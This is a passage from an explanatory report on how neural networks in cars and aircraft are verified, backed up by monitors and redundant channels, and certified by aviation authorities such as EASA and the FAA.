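The ACAS Xu proofs cover single advisories, but safety depends on whether the aircraft stay apart. Each advisory changes the aircraft's path and therefore the network's next input. To cover a whole encounter, a verifier starts with a set of possible situations, calculates every advisory the network could give, works out where the aircraft could be a moment later, and repeats. Its bounds are slightly too wide at each step, and the excess can build up.

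*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on twelve problems of this kind. One involves VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that uses nine networks of a hundred neurons each to advise pilots to climb or descend. The pilot's aircraft starts about 130 feet above another aircraft and is descending. The property requires the two to be more than 100 feet apart vertically at each of the next ten seconds.

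The result depends on the pilot as well as the network. The tools can simplify the problem by assuming how strongly the pilot responds to an advisory. With a medium response, a verifier called CORA proved the property for descents of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and found violations at 25.5 and 28.5. With the least helpful response, it proved the property only at 19.5. (A violation here doesn't mean a collision, because the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from meeting horizontally.)

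In another problem, a small network controls a car's speed. CORA took about three seconds to prove that the car keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead starts to slow down. The proof assumes that the network is given the correct distance, but in a real car that number may come from another network that processes camera images. For a spacecraft docking over 40 seconds, CORA reached no answer because its estimate of the spacecraft's possible positions grew too large.

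### Proofs about the code around the network

Conventional software surrounds every network in a car or aircraft, and AI could make it much cheaper to prove that software correct. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects such proofs to become common because the AI's mistakes do no harm, since a small, trusted program checks each proof, rejects it if it is invalid and makes the AI try again.

Carmakers could use such proofs for the code that delivers camera images to the network, the code that passes the network's commands to the brakes, and a simple backup that stops the car. Engineers can state what this code must do, such as never crash because of a memory error. But nobody has yet defined "the detector finds every pedestrian" in terms of pixels, so even an AI that is good at writing proofs would have no statement to prove.

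## Can the rest of the system make up for an unreliable network?

Engineers have long built dependable systems out of parts that sometimes fail. A network that misses one pedestrian in a thousand might be acceptable in a car if something else catches nearly all of those misses in time. This backup could be a simpler controller, a second set of sensors, a monitor or a person. It helps only if it doesn't fail in the same situations as the network, and if the system can respond safely once it notices the problem.

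### A simple controller in reserve

Suppose a network controls a car's speed. It drives smoothly, but nobody can show that it never gets too close to an obstacle. Engineers can add a small conventional program that checks the gap many times a second. The network stays in control while the gap is long enough to stop in. When the gap shrinks to that limit, a switch hands control to another simple program that only brakes. Engineers call this design the Simplex pattern, or runtime assurance. The car's safety depends on the check, the switch and the braking program, which are small enough to verify.

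The limit depends on the car's speed, reaction time and braking rate. A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres a second. If it reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s², it needs 0.5 × 13.9 + 13.9² / (2 × 6) ≈ 23 metres to stop. With a limit of 20 metres, the car would brake too late, while a limit of 60 metres would make it brake so often that the network would rarely be driving.

Aviation has a standard for this design, ASTM F3269-21. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) explains that the standard offers another route to certification for functions that engineers cannot prove safe in advance. The standard leaves designers to decide where to set the limits and how to switch without flipping back and forth. The monitor must also be trustworthy. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues had to follow strict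 aeronautical standards when they developed the monitor for Volocopter's electric aircraft described in *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024).

Runtime assurance works well when a network chooses actions and a separate instrument measures the danger, but it works badly when it relies on the network for that measurement. If a pedestrian detector misses someone, the program that checks the gap also gets data showing an empty road, and it lets the car drive on. The program needs its own source of information to catch the missed pedestrian.

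### What a second channel is worth

Suppose a car has two separate detection channels, and each misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same pedestrian once in a million. Now suppose that 5% of each channel's misses have a cause that affects both. The joint rate becomes

0.05 × 10⁻³ + (0.95 × 10⁻³)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵

or one pedestrian in 20,000, which is fifty times worse. Almost all of it comes from the first term, the common-cause failures. If the 5% share stays the same, making both channels ten times better improves the joint rate only tenfold, not a hundredfold. A third channel with the same weakness adds almost nothing.

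Duplicating hardware works well because parts mostly wear out independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs also fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at universities in Virginia and California wrote 27 programs to one specification without discussing it with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After passing 200 acceptance tests, every program ran on the same million inputs.

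Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, given their individual failure rates, but this happened on 1,255. The excess was much larger for some pairs. By chance, one Virginia program and one California program should have failed together about 0.3 times in the whole experiment, but the Virginia program failed on 323 inputs and the California program failed on all of them too.

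The programmers made the same mistakes without copying each other, apparently because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which goes wrong when a computer rounds numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a line in two different ways. The programmers were students and the programs were short, but the most experienced real-time programmer among them also made several of the common mistakes. Knight and Leveson concluded that extra versions may help less than the multiplication suggests, not that they are useless. Two programs that fail on the same input may also give different wrong answers, which a comparison would catch.

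(AI has made extra versions cheap, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with them again. Versions from one language model could well have even more mistakes in common.)

The experiment by D'Amour and colleagues allows a similar calculation for neural networks. Each of their fifty copies of ResNet-50 was wrong on about 24.1% of the standard test images. If the errors were independent, two copies would both be wrong on 5.8% of the images. But any two copies gave different answers on only 16%. Two copies always give different answers when exactly one is wrong, so each can be wrong alone on at most about 8%. Both must therefore be wrong on at least 16% of the images (24.1% minus 8%), nearly three times the rate for independent errors.

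Those copies had the same design and training images, so they are poor backups for each other. But a different design might not be enough. When Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, it was still vulnerable to ring attacks.

### Mobileye's multiplication

Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance and self-driving systems, uses two subsystems with different sensors. One uses only cameras, and the other uses radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Each builds its own complete picture of the surroundings. Mobileye states in its safety methodology that this separation makes the probability of missing a critical object the product of the two subsystems' probabilities of missing it.

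Weast (2020), writing for Intel, which then owned Mobileye, compares a pair of redundant subsystems with a human driver in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*. A human driver causes an injury crash about once in 50,000 hours. If two subsystems each fail dangerously once in 10,000 hours, they fail together once in 100 million hours, which is 2,000 times better than the human driver (Weast gives 10,000, apparently by mistake). Because the failure rates multiply, each subsystem also needs much less testing. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, tens of thousands of hours of data are enough to validate a subsystem, while a system that merges all its sensors early would need hundreds of millions after every software update.

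The result depends heavily on how many failures have a common cause:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Time between joint failures | Compared with a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 million hours | 2,000 times better |
| 0.1% | 9 million hours | 180 times better |
| 1% | 1 million hours | 20 times better |
| 5% | 200,000 hours | 4 times better |
| 20% | 50,000 hours | The same |

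(The table follows Weast in counting two failures as simultaneous if they happen in the same hour. Failures that last only seconds would coincide by chance even less often, but this would hardly change the lower rows.)

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which sets out Mobileye's approach, allows for some dependence between subsystems' mistakes. It considers three subsystems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. Each can make two kinds of mistake, missing a danger or reporting one that isn't there. Let p be the highest probability that any one subsystem makes a given kind of mistake. Two subsystems both make the same kind of mistake with probability at most cp², where c is 1 if their mistakes are independent. There are three pairs of subsystems and two kinds of mistake, so the vote goes wrong with probability at most 6cp². If c is 1 and p is 10⁻⁵,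 this gives 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the paper's target of 10⁻⁹. Developers would then need on the order of 10⁵ test examples instead of 10⁹.

But c has to stay close to 1. If 5% of failures have a common cause, c is 0.05/p, or 5,000 in this example, and the bound rises to 3 × 10⁻⁶. To meet the target, c can be at most about 1.7, so a second subsystem may share only about one in 60,000 of the first one's misses. At one miss per 100,000 examples, developers would need six billion examples to collect 60,000 misses from one subsystem. The method saves data only if they assume near-independence without measuring it. Butler and Finelli made the same objection to multi-version software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*.

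Mobileye argues that its two subsystems fail independently because their sensors have different physical weaknesses. Radar works in bad weather but can be confused by metal objects, while cameras have the opposite problem. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but it tends to make a camera miss objects and a lidar report objects that don't exist. These differences are good reasons to expect few common failures from weather and light. Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, compares the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely both are to crash at once. But both phones would lose their signal in a tunnel, and both subsystems could likewise fail because of a wrong entry in a map they share or a kind of obstacle that is rare in the training data for both.

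Separate channels are still better than one. When they disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and the car can react. But if both miss the same pedestrian, the logs show nothing unusual, and the error goes unnoticed unless there is a crash or someone checks the recording.

The system also needs a rule for what to do when sensors disagree. Suppose three independent sensors each miss a danger with probability 10⁻³ and raise a false alarm with the same probability. If the car brakes whenever any sensor detects a danger, it misses a danger with probability 10⁻⁹ but brakes unnecessarily with probability 3 × 10⁻³. If it follows the majority, both probabilities are about 3 × 10⁻⁶.

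In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) call a long average time between failures critical but not sufficient, and say developers must also eliminate unreasonable risks. In a 2025 talk, Shashua gave the example of a baby lying on the road, according to Driving Vision News.

### Networks that abstain

A network can also be set up to give no answer when its confidence is low. A hospital might let a network report on scans when its confidence is high and send the rest to a doctor. But a network can be wrong even when its confidence is high, so someone has to decide how much confidence is enough.

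Conformal prediction sets that level from data. Developers take, for example, 1,000 labelled scans kept out of training and record the probability the network gave to the correct diagnosis for each. They sort these probabilities from highest to lowest and use the 991st as the cutoff. For a new scan, the system lists every diagnosis to which the network gives at least that probability. If the new scan comes from the same source as the 1,000, the list has at least a 99% chance of including the correct diagnosis, however accurate the network is. The system can act when the list has one entry and abstain when it has several.

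The guarantee is an average over all scans. Suppose 5% of patients have a subtle fracture, and the list leaves out the correct diagnosis for a fifth of them but for nobody else. The list still includes the correct diagnosis 99% of the time. The guarantee also doesn't apply specifically to the cases in which the system acts alone. If 200 of 1,000 scans produce a single diagnosis, and all ten errors are among them, the system is wrong in 5% of those cases. Guaranteeing a very low error rate also takes a lot of data. To guarantee a rate of one error in 100,000, developers need about 100,000 labelled scans. With fewer, the list has to include every possible diagnosis.

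Conformal prediction also assumes that conditions haven't changed, so many runtime monitors look for inputs unlike the training data. These inputs are difficult to detect. Valentin (2022) notes in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* that simple detectors often give familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlapping scores.

Such a detector does not catch errors on inputs that look ordinary. The X-rays of collapsed lungs without a chest drain came from the same collection as the others, and the network still missed many of them. Comparing two networks catches some errors of this kind. The ResNet-50 figures imply that a second copy would disagree with the first on between a third and two-thirds of the first one's errors on ordinary test images, depending on how often two wrong copies give different wrong answers. On the remaining errors, both copies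 give the same wrong answer, so the comparison does not detect them.

A monitor's false alarms limit how sensitive it can be. A monitor that catches 90% of errors reduces a miss rate of one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. But if it also raises a false alarm on 1% of frames, a car that processes ten frames a second gets 360 false alarms an hour. Developers can reduce false alarms by making the monitor less sensitive, but then it catches fewer errors.

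### How a system can tell that it is inside its ODD

A program can't check a condition such as "good visibility" unless someone turns it into numbers that the system can measure. Torens and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, did this for an air taxi that must not land on people. They flew a six-rotor drone with a downward-facing camera and a network that marks people in the images. They limited the network's ODD to:

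- heights of 20 to 50 metres above the ground
- speeds of up to 10 metres per second
- camera angles within 10° of vertical
- positions inside set boundaries on one airfield.

One monitor checked these limits. Another measured the brightness, saturation, contrast and number of edges in each image. A switch treated the network's output as trustworthy only if neither monitor flagged a problem.

In October 2022, the team made twelve flights, most of them over mannequins, and deliberately flew some too high, too low, too fast or with a tilted camera. They labelled 587 of the images by hand:

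| | All flights | Inside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mannequins that the network found | 51% | 87% |
| Share of detections that were correct | 74% | 96% |

Staying within the limits helped a great deal, but the network still missed 13% of the mannequins in conditions that the ODD monitor accepts. The real share may be a little lower, because the team also counted a mannequin as missed if the network's box overlapped it too little. A hovering air taxi can take many images before it lands, but errors in successive images of the same person are not independent.

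On the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to blur the picture. Brightness, saturation and contrast hardly changed, but the edge measure fell to 0.01 or less, compared with at least 0.1 on flights inside the ODD. The monitor could detect the blur only because the team had chosen to measure edges.

Separate limits for each quantity are also crude. An aircraft might be able to land safely at high speed or in poor visibility, but not both. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) derive such combinations from recorded conditions that count as inside the ODD:

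1. Each recorded point gets a bell-shaped function, which is 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance.
2. For new conditions x, the method combines the values of all these functions as α(x) = 1 − Π(1 − αᵢ(x)). Two points that give 0.5 and 0.4, for example, combine to 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7.
3. The system is inside its ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold. Developers set the threshold by conformal calibration on points they held back, so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of acceptable conditions.
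4. If a point known to be outside the ODD scores too high, the method narrows the functions around it until its score is low enough.

This avoids one weakness of simple ranges, which can include combinations that nobody has recorded. But the calibration limits only how often the system wrongly rejects acceptable conditions. The dangerous error is accepting bad ones, and to prevent that the method relies only on known outside points and the distance from recorded data. It also works on quantities such as speed and weather, so it can confirm that the conditions are familiar, but not that the network detects everyone on the ground.

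### Handing over to a person

In the German flight tests, the fallback was a pilot, and the monitors were not yet connected to the autopilot. In the team's design, a warning light comes on when the drone leaves its ODD, and the pilot sees the camera image and decides whether to abort. In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) propose a similar role for remote operators, who would watch a fleet of cars and take over when a car can't resolve a problem itself.

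Relying on a person to step in can work when there is time. For example, an operator can guide a stopped car around a fallen tree. But at 50 km/h, a car travels about 70 metres in the five seconds someone might need to look up, understand the scene and react. Cummings's simulator study suggests that attention also fades. Fog, darkness and low sun make it harder for both the person and the camera to see, so the two are not fully independent. If the monitor also misses the problem, the person gets no warning.

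### When is there a safe way out?

Aslam and colleagues tested their monitors in a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In one test, they placed a box with a poster of a car on it in the road. The camera network classified it as a truck, but the lidar network did not recognise a vehicle. The monitor detected the disagreement and triggered an emergency stop. In another test, a second monitor stopped the car for a person lying on the ground, a posture missing from the training data. These demonstrations did not measure how often the monitors work.

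The design also includes a backup that could keep the car driving. It uses no AI and recognises objects by the size and shape of groups of lidar points, representing pedestrians as cylinders. The team has not yet tested switching to it. A person lying down doesn't look much like an upright cylinder, so the backup might work poorly in the situation that triggers the switch.

Stopping is simpler, and it works well for many machines. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red whenever two separate programs disagreed. A car can usually stop too, but stopping can be dangerous. If a monitor orders a stop once every 100 hours, and one stop in 100,000 leads to a serious crash, the stops alone cause 10⁻⁷ serious crashes per hour.

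An aircraft cannot stop in flight, but it can often do without a particular function. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the flaps and slats on the wings. If they disagreed for too long, the system disconnected, and backup procedures let the crew fly on and land. Similarly, if the air taxi's person detector wrongly reports someone on the landing site, the aircraft can hover, ask a pilot or go elsewhere. But Torens and colleagues note that such errors become dangerous once the alternatives run out, for example if false detections block several landing sites at once.

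If the aircraft can't do without the function, the backup has to do the job nearly as well as the network. If a simple, verified program can do that, the network is needed only for comfort or efficiency. If the backup has to be another network, both networks may fail for the same reasons.

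## How do aviation authorities plan to certify neural networks?

A manufacturer needs an aviation authority's approval before anyone relies on a neural network in an aircraft. The authorities' existing procedure for approving software assumes that people wrote it. EASA began work on a similar procedure for trained networks in 2019, and the FAA followed two or three years later. Neither has finished, and both are starting with functions whose failure could not destroy an aircraft.

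### The route for conventional software

Most airborne software is assessed against DO-178C, a standard that the US industry body RTCA published in 2011 and that both authorities accept. Software is first assigned a level based on how severe the effects of a failure could be: A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for no effect on safety. Level A software has to meet 71 objectives, level C 62 and level D 26.

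Many of these objectives concern how requirements become code. Engineers write requirements, refine them until a programmer can code from them, and record which lines implement which requirement. Reviewers check these records for requirements that no code implements and for code that no requirement calls for, since such code may do something nobody intended.

Engineers also derive the tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code the tests run. Suppose a warning has to sound when the aircraft is below 500 feet and its landing gear is up. At level C, the tests must run every statement, so one test in which the warning sounds is enough. At level B, they must also include a case in which it stays silent. At level A, they must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes three tests: low with the gear up, low with the gear down, and high with the gear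 up. If no test reaches some piece of code, engineers have to find out why it is there.

None of this produces a failure rate. According to DO-178C, developing software to a certain level does not assign it one.

### Why each step breaks down

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* describes what happens when the airborne software to be certified is a trained network. It was written by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from two helicopter makers and the avionics company Collins Aerospace.

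Engineers can require a network to find other aircraft in camera images, but they can't refine that requirement into instructions for a programmer, because the network's detailed behaviour comes from the training images. As a result, nobody can trace a particular weight to the requirement it implements, or tell whether it implements one at all.

Measuring test coverage becomes almost meaningless for a neural network. The program that runs a network is a short set of loops that multiply, add and pass on the results, and every image goes through the same loops. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test case can therefore reach 100% coverage. In ordinary software, measuring coverage helps to expose unintended functions. It would not have exposed the X-ray network's reliance on chest drains, because that reliance was spread over weights that every image uses.

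Developers train networks on powerful computers with software that is often unsuitable for an aircraft, then convert the result to run on a much smaller machine. This complicates certification because the network that flies may differ slightly from the one they tested.

### Learning assurance

EASA plans to certify neural networks through learning assurance, the planned activities by which a developer shows that it has found and corrected errors in the data, the training and the trained network. The agency developed the idea with Daedalean, a Swiss company that makes flight-control software, in two projects between July 2019 and May 2021. The first project used a system that guides landings by camera, and the second used one that detects other aircraft.

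Conventional development follows a V. Engineers go down one side from requirements to code, and up the other side through tests of ever larger parts. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe how a second V for data and training turns this into a W. For an aircraft detector, the steps would look roughly like this:

1. **Requirements.** Engineers decide what the system must do and which part of that falls to the network, for example reporting every aircraft within two kilometres in daylight.
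2. **Data management.** They collect and label images and divide them into sets for training, validation and testing.
3. **Learning process management.** Before training, they choose the designs to try, the measure of success and the rule for picking a winner.
4. **Training.** They train the candidates, compare them on the validation images and keep the best one.
5. **Learning process verification.** They run that one network on the test images, estimate how it will do on new ones, and pass its failures to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole system.
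6. **Implementation.** They convert the network for the aircraft's computer.
7. **Verification of the deployed network.** They check its speed and memory use, and whether it is still as accurate as before the conversion.
8. **Independent verification of data and learning.** They return to the data to check that it fits the requirements and that the project used it correctly.
9. **Verification of the requirements.** They test the complete system in the conventional way.

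Developers must not use the test images in step 4. Suppose they train a hundred networks that all have a true error rate of 5%, and compare them on 1,000 test images. If the networks' errors are independent, the best network will show an error rate of about 3.3% by chance, and the developers will pick it and report that figure. Cima and colleagues correct a sentence in the first project's report that readers could have taken as permission to use the test set this way.

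During the conversion in step 6, developers often store the weights less precisely to save time and memory. They then have to either show again that any guarantee about the original network holds for the converted one, or prove that the conversion preserves it. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA also expects a new analysis whenever the chip or the software around the network changes, so an approval does not automatically carry over to new hardware.

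### Enough of the right data

In learning assurance, data takes over much of the role of written requirements, so EASA wants evidence that the data is complete and representative. Complete data covers all the conditions the network must work in. Representative data contains those conditions in the proportions in which they occur.

Making a data set representative conflicts with making it complete. A representative set of flight images has hardly any with a low sun behind a white glider, while a complete set needs enough of them for training and testing. Developers can train on a set with extra rare cases, but if they also test on it, they have to weight the results by how often each case occurs in operation to get a failure rate.

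To judge either property, developers have to describe the operating conditions in terms that apply to images. EASA therefore distinguishes between the operational domain of the whole system and a more detailed ODD for the network. For example, a range of two kilometres in the system's domain becomes a size in pixels in the network's ODD. An aircraft with a ten-metre wingspan at that distance is about 19 pixels wide in a camera that spreads 4,000 pixels over a 60° view. Developers have to translate haze, background and the direction of the sun in a similar way.

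*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) says that EASA states these objectives but not how to meet them. The paper proposes a step-by-step method for deriving the network's ODD from the system's, including the range and distribution of each quantity, and tries it on a collision-avoidance system. The resulting ODD was more detailed than earlier ones for the same use. But that network receives only a few numbers, such as distance and speed, which are much easier to list than everything that can affect a photograph.

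To find out which methods work, EASA also commissioned a two-year research project called MLEAP, which the EU's Horizon Europe programme funded. Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues, in *MLEAP*, summarise its results, which appeared in May 2024. The team, from Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the company Numalis, tried methods on three applications:

- transcribing air traffic controllers' spoken instructions, with a target of at most 10% wrong words
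- finding damage such as dents and lightning strikes in photographs of aircraft, with a target of 95% accuracy
- reproducing the tables of the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu.

The team identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether data is complete and representative. None of the methods it tested could isolate even some of them. The methods gave vague indications that an expert had to interpret, and they gave no useful results on speech. The team still found them helpful for organising an assessment. So a developer can document how it chose its data and look for obvious gaps, but it can't use these methods to confirm that no gaps remain.

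The targets also need interpretation. The instruction "climb flight level three five zero" has six words, so a transcriber with an independent 10% chance of error on each word would get the whole instruction right only 53% of the time. An error in a digit also matters more than one in a greeting. Belkacem and colleagues similarly argue that the safety of a system with 95% accuracy depends on how the errors in the other 5% are distributed and whether the rest of the system can handle them.

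### How tight are the guarantees?

Because a network partly memorises its training images, it usually does better on them than on new ones. This difference in performance is called the generalisation gap, and one objective in EASA's guidance is for developers to put a numerical limit on it.

Learning theory offers such limits. In one of the simplest, training picks one network out of N possible ones, using n independent examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

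gap ≤ √[(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

The formula includes N because the more networks training can choose from, the easier it is for one of them to fit the examples by luck. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each has 2³²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, so ln N is about 22 million. With a million training images, the formula limits the gap to 330 percentage points, which is uninformative because two error rates can't differ by more than 100 points. Developers would need about 110 billion images to lower the limit to one percentage point.

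Researchers have found much sharper limits, and the MLEAP team tried several on its applications. Belkacem and colleagues report that the limits were inconclusive for deep networks but precise for networks of moderate size, which gave them more confidence that those networks' results on the test data would hold up. The team also warns that some measures suggested by theory are misleading in practice, because networks that score better on them generalise worse.

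Developers of a deep network can get a much tighter limit from the separate test set. By then training has finished and only one network is left to judge, so N is 1 and its logarithm is 0. With a million test images and 95% confidence, the gap between the measured and true error rates is at most 0.12 percentage points. For rare failures, the 3/p rule gives an even tighter limit.

All these formulas assume that new images come from the same source as the old ones, and none of them checks this. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, which justify a margin of 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence. On new images collected by Recht and colleagues, the best network's error rate was 2.9 points higher than on the test set, so most of the risk came from the assumption rather than from the limited number of test images.

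Belkacem and colleagues recommend combining the limits with statistical tests, simulation, conformal prediction and an analysis of individual errors. They also found that current methods for verifying robustness mostly prove properties only near particular inputs. The exceptions were networks with so few input variables that a proof could cover every possible input, so ACAS Xu is again much easier to verify than a network that processes camera images.

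### What the rules cover so far

Developers proposed deep networks in certification projects before EASA had rules for them. In April 2022, the agency issued a special condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), which supplements the rules for small aeroplanes. Applicants under it have to meet the relevant objectives in EASA's concept paper, a guidance document first published in December 2021. In the second issue, published in March 2024, EASA calls the objectives usable but not definitive, and does not promise approval to anyone who meets them.

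EASA sorts applications by how much they leave to people. At Level 1, AI assists a person. At Level 2, it makes some decisions automatically while a person oversees it. At Level 3, it operates with little or no human intervention. (A Level 0 covers systems that only gather and analyse information.)

On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, which also respond to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes them as a general framework for Levels 1 and 2, which a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply to individual areas of aviation. Comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that, as of 10 September, EASA had not yet responded to the comments or published the second proposal. EASA (2026) also released a third issue of the concept paper on 3 June for comment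 until 12 August.

The industry is writing its own standard to go with these rules. In 2019, SAE International, an engineers' association, and EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart, formed a joint committee to write it, under the two names ED-324 and ARP6983. By August 2025, the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). That date has passed, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists the document as a draft with a new target of 31 December 2026.

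The FAA works from individual projects towards general rules. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues' summary of its 2024 roadmap, developers should use existing procedures unless these clearly don't work, and should start with less critical functions. The agency settles new questions in an "issue paper" for each project. At first, it will consider only "learned" AI, which stays fixed once in service, and not "learning" AI, which keeps changing.

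| Document | Date | Learning methods | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Mainly supervised learning, finished before use | Levels 1 and 2 |
| EASA proposed rules, NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | Supervised and unsupervised learning | Levels 1 and 2 |
| EASA concept paper, proposed Issue 03 | June 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Adds Level 3 |
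| ED-324 / ARP6983, first issue | Draft | Supervised learning, finished before use | Aircraft with or without crew, and air traffic systems |
| FAA roadmap | 2024 | Fixed networks first | Advice to pilots and other less critical functions first |

(Supervised learning uses labelled examples, unsupervised learning looks for patterns in unlabelled data, and reinforcement learning works by trial and error. Symbolic AI follows explicit rules.)

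The limits on severity are tighter than they appear in the table. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as initially accepting only applications that have no networks at level A or B. The draft of ED-324 likewise covers nothing above level C or its equivalent in air traffic control, so developers can't use the standard if the hazard analysis gives a higher level. EASA also doesn't let developers assign a network a lower level just because it is part of a larger system.

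These rules therefore allow a network to contribute to failures no more severe than major, for which the permitted rate is about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. An air taxi without a pilot would probably need networks for functions whose failure would be more severe. The third concept paper explores Level 3 automation, including such operations, but doesn't lift the limit on severity.

### What has been approved?

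The most concrete case is a tool from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Its small neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins and the FAA chose it for a trial because it is at level D and the pilot can ignore its advice.

Collins first sent the FAA a description of the network and its ODD, the training data and procedure, and the test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on what evidence would show compliance, and the FAA recorded this in an approved issue paper, which applies to several of its equipment standards. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, present this as proof that existing procedures can handle a network.

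It shows that an authority and a manufacturer can agree on the paperwork. It shows less about reliability, because the task is unusually favourable. The original algorithm can supply a correct answer for any test case, so developers don't need people to label data. A poor recommendation would also mostly just waste fuel. A network that detects aircraft in camera images has neither advantage.

In *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*, Dubois (2024) reported that the AI programme manager at EASA, Europe's aviation regulator, said the framework would allow a first approval of a Level 1 system in 2025. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois named a warning system for runway overruns as the likely first case, followed by traffic detection. EASA's 2024 concept paper also works through air traffic control examples, such as predicting climb rates and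 spacing aircraft on approach, but these test the guidance and are not approvals. In February 2026, Werner and colleagues wrote that aviation still had no certification process for AI-based systems.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a final report from June 2026 on American research done between 2021 and 2024, also describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

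### Does a careful process show a low failure rate?

Learning assurance consists mostly of tasks that developers must complete. Critics can object that a team could complete them all and still produce a network that fails too often. Work by D'Amour and colleagues supports this objection. They trained fifty copies of ResNet-50 using the same process, and the copies were nearly equal in accuracy on the standard test but differed more on degraded images.

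Defenders can reply that authorities approve ordinary software in the same way. If a careful process is good enough for a flight-control program, it seems unfair to require more for a network with a far less dangerous job.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. Rushby and Littlewood have proposed a way to connect process with failure rate for ordinary programs. A careful process makes it more likely that a program has no dangerous faults at all, and a program without faults never fails. The probability of failure on a demand is then

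P(the program has a fault) × P(it fails on a demand, if it has a fault)

If an assessor is 99% sure that a system has no fault, and a faulty version would fail on one demand in 1,000, the probability of failure on a given demand is 0.01 × 0.001, or 10⁻⁵. Better evidence of correctness lowers the probability of a fault, even if nobody can measure how often a faulty version would fail.

For a network that interprets images, the first factor is 1, because its developers have already counted errors on the test set. More reviews of its data may well reduce those errors, but they can't justify hoping for none, so the safety argument has to rest entirely on the failure rate. The argument is different for networks with few inputs. Werner and colleagues describe a collision avoidance design called Safety Net, which combines networks with other components so that the compressed tables still give correct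 answers. Freedom from faults is a realistic goal for such a system.

Ordinary software also has a track record. Airliners have used programs developed under DO-178C and its predecessors since the 1980s and now fly tens of millions of hours a year, which gives authorities some idea of how well the process works. The process was better at checking the code than at checking whether the requirements were safe. On the 737 MAX, for example, the flight-control software that contributed to two crashes did broadly what its requirements specified. With a neural network, the data takes over much of the requirements' role, so certification depends more on checking whether the specified behavior is safe, which the old process did less well.

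But learning assurance requires more than good procedure. SAE International and EUROCAE call their standard performance-based because "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". They also say that a deployed network is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. For a network with a known error rate, "correct" must therefore mean that it stays within the accepted rate. Developers of ordinary software never have to produce an error rate.

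The limit on severity makes this demand more reasonable. Suppose an aircraft meets conflicting traffic once every 100 flight hours, and an authority classes a missed warning as major. A limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour then allows the detector to miss one such encounter in 1,000. About 3,000 representative encounters without a miss would support the claim that the detector meets this limit, and a determined company could record or stage that many. If a missed warning were catastrophic, the limit of 10⁻⁹ would require 30 million encounters. At level C, authorities can therefore ask for direct evidence of the failure rate instead of relying on the process alone.

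But a test on 3,000 encounters in clear weather would show little about how a network performs in haze. The MLEAP team found no method that measures how representative data is, so the value of a test result still depends on experts' judgement of the data. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to relying on "black box" systems that people can't follow, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. EASA requires explanations suited to engineers and to pilots, and extra safety measures where nobody can fully explain a network. An explanation can reveal that a detector relies on the wrong part of an image, but it doesn't show how often the detector misses something as a result.

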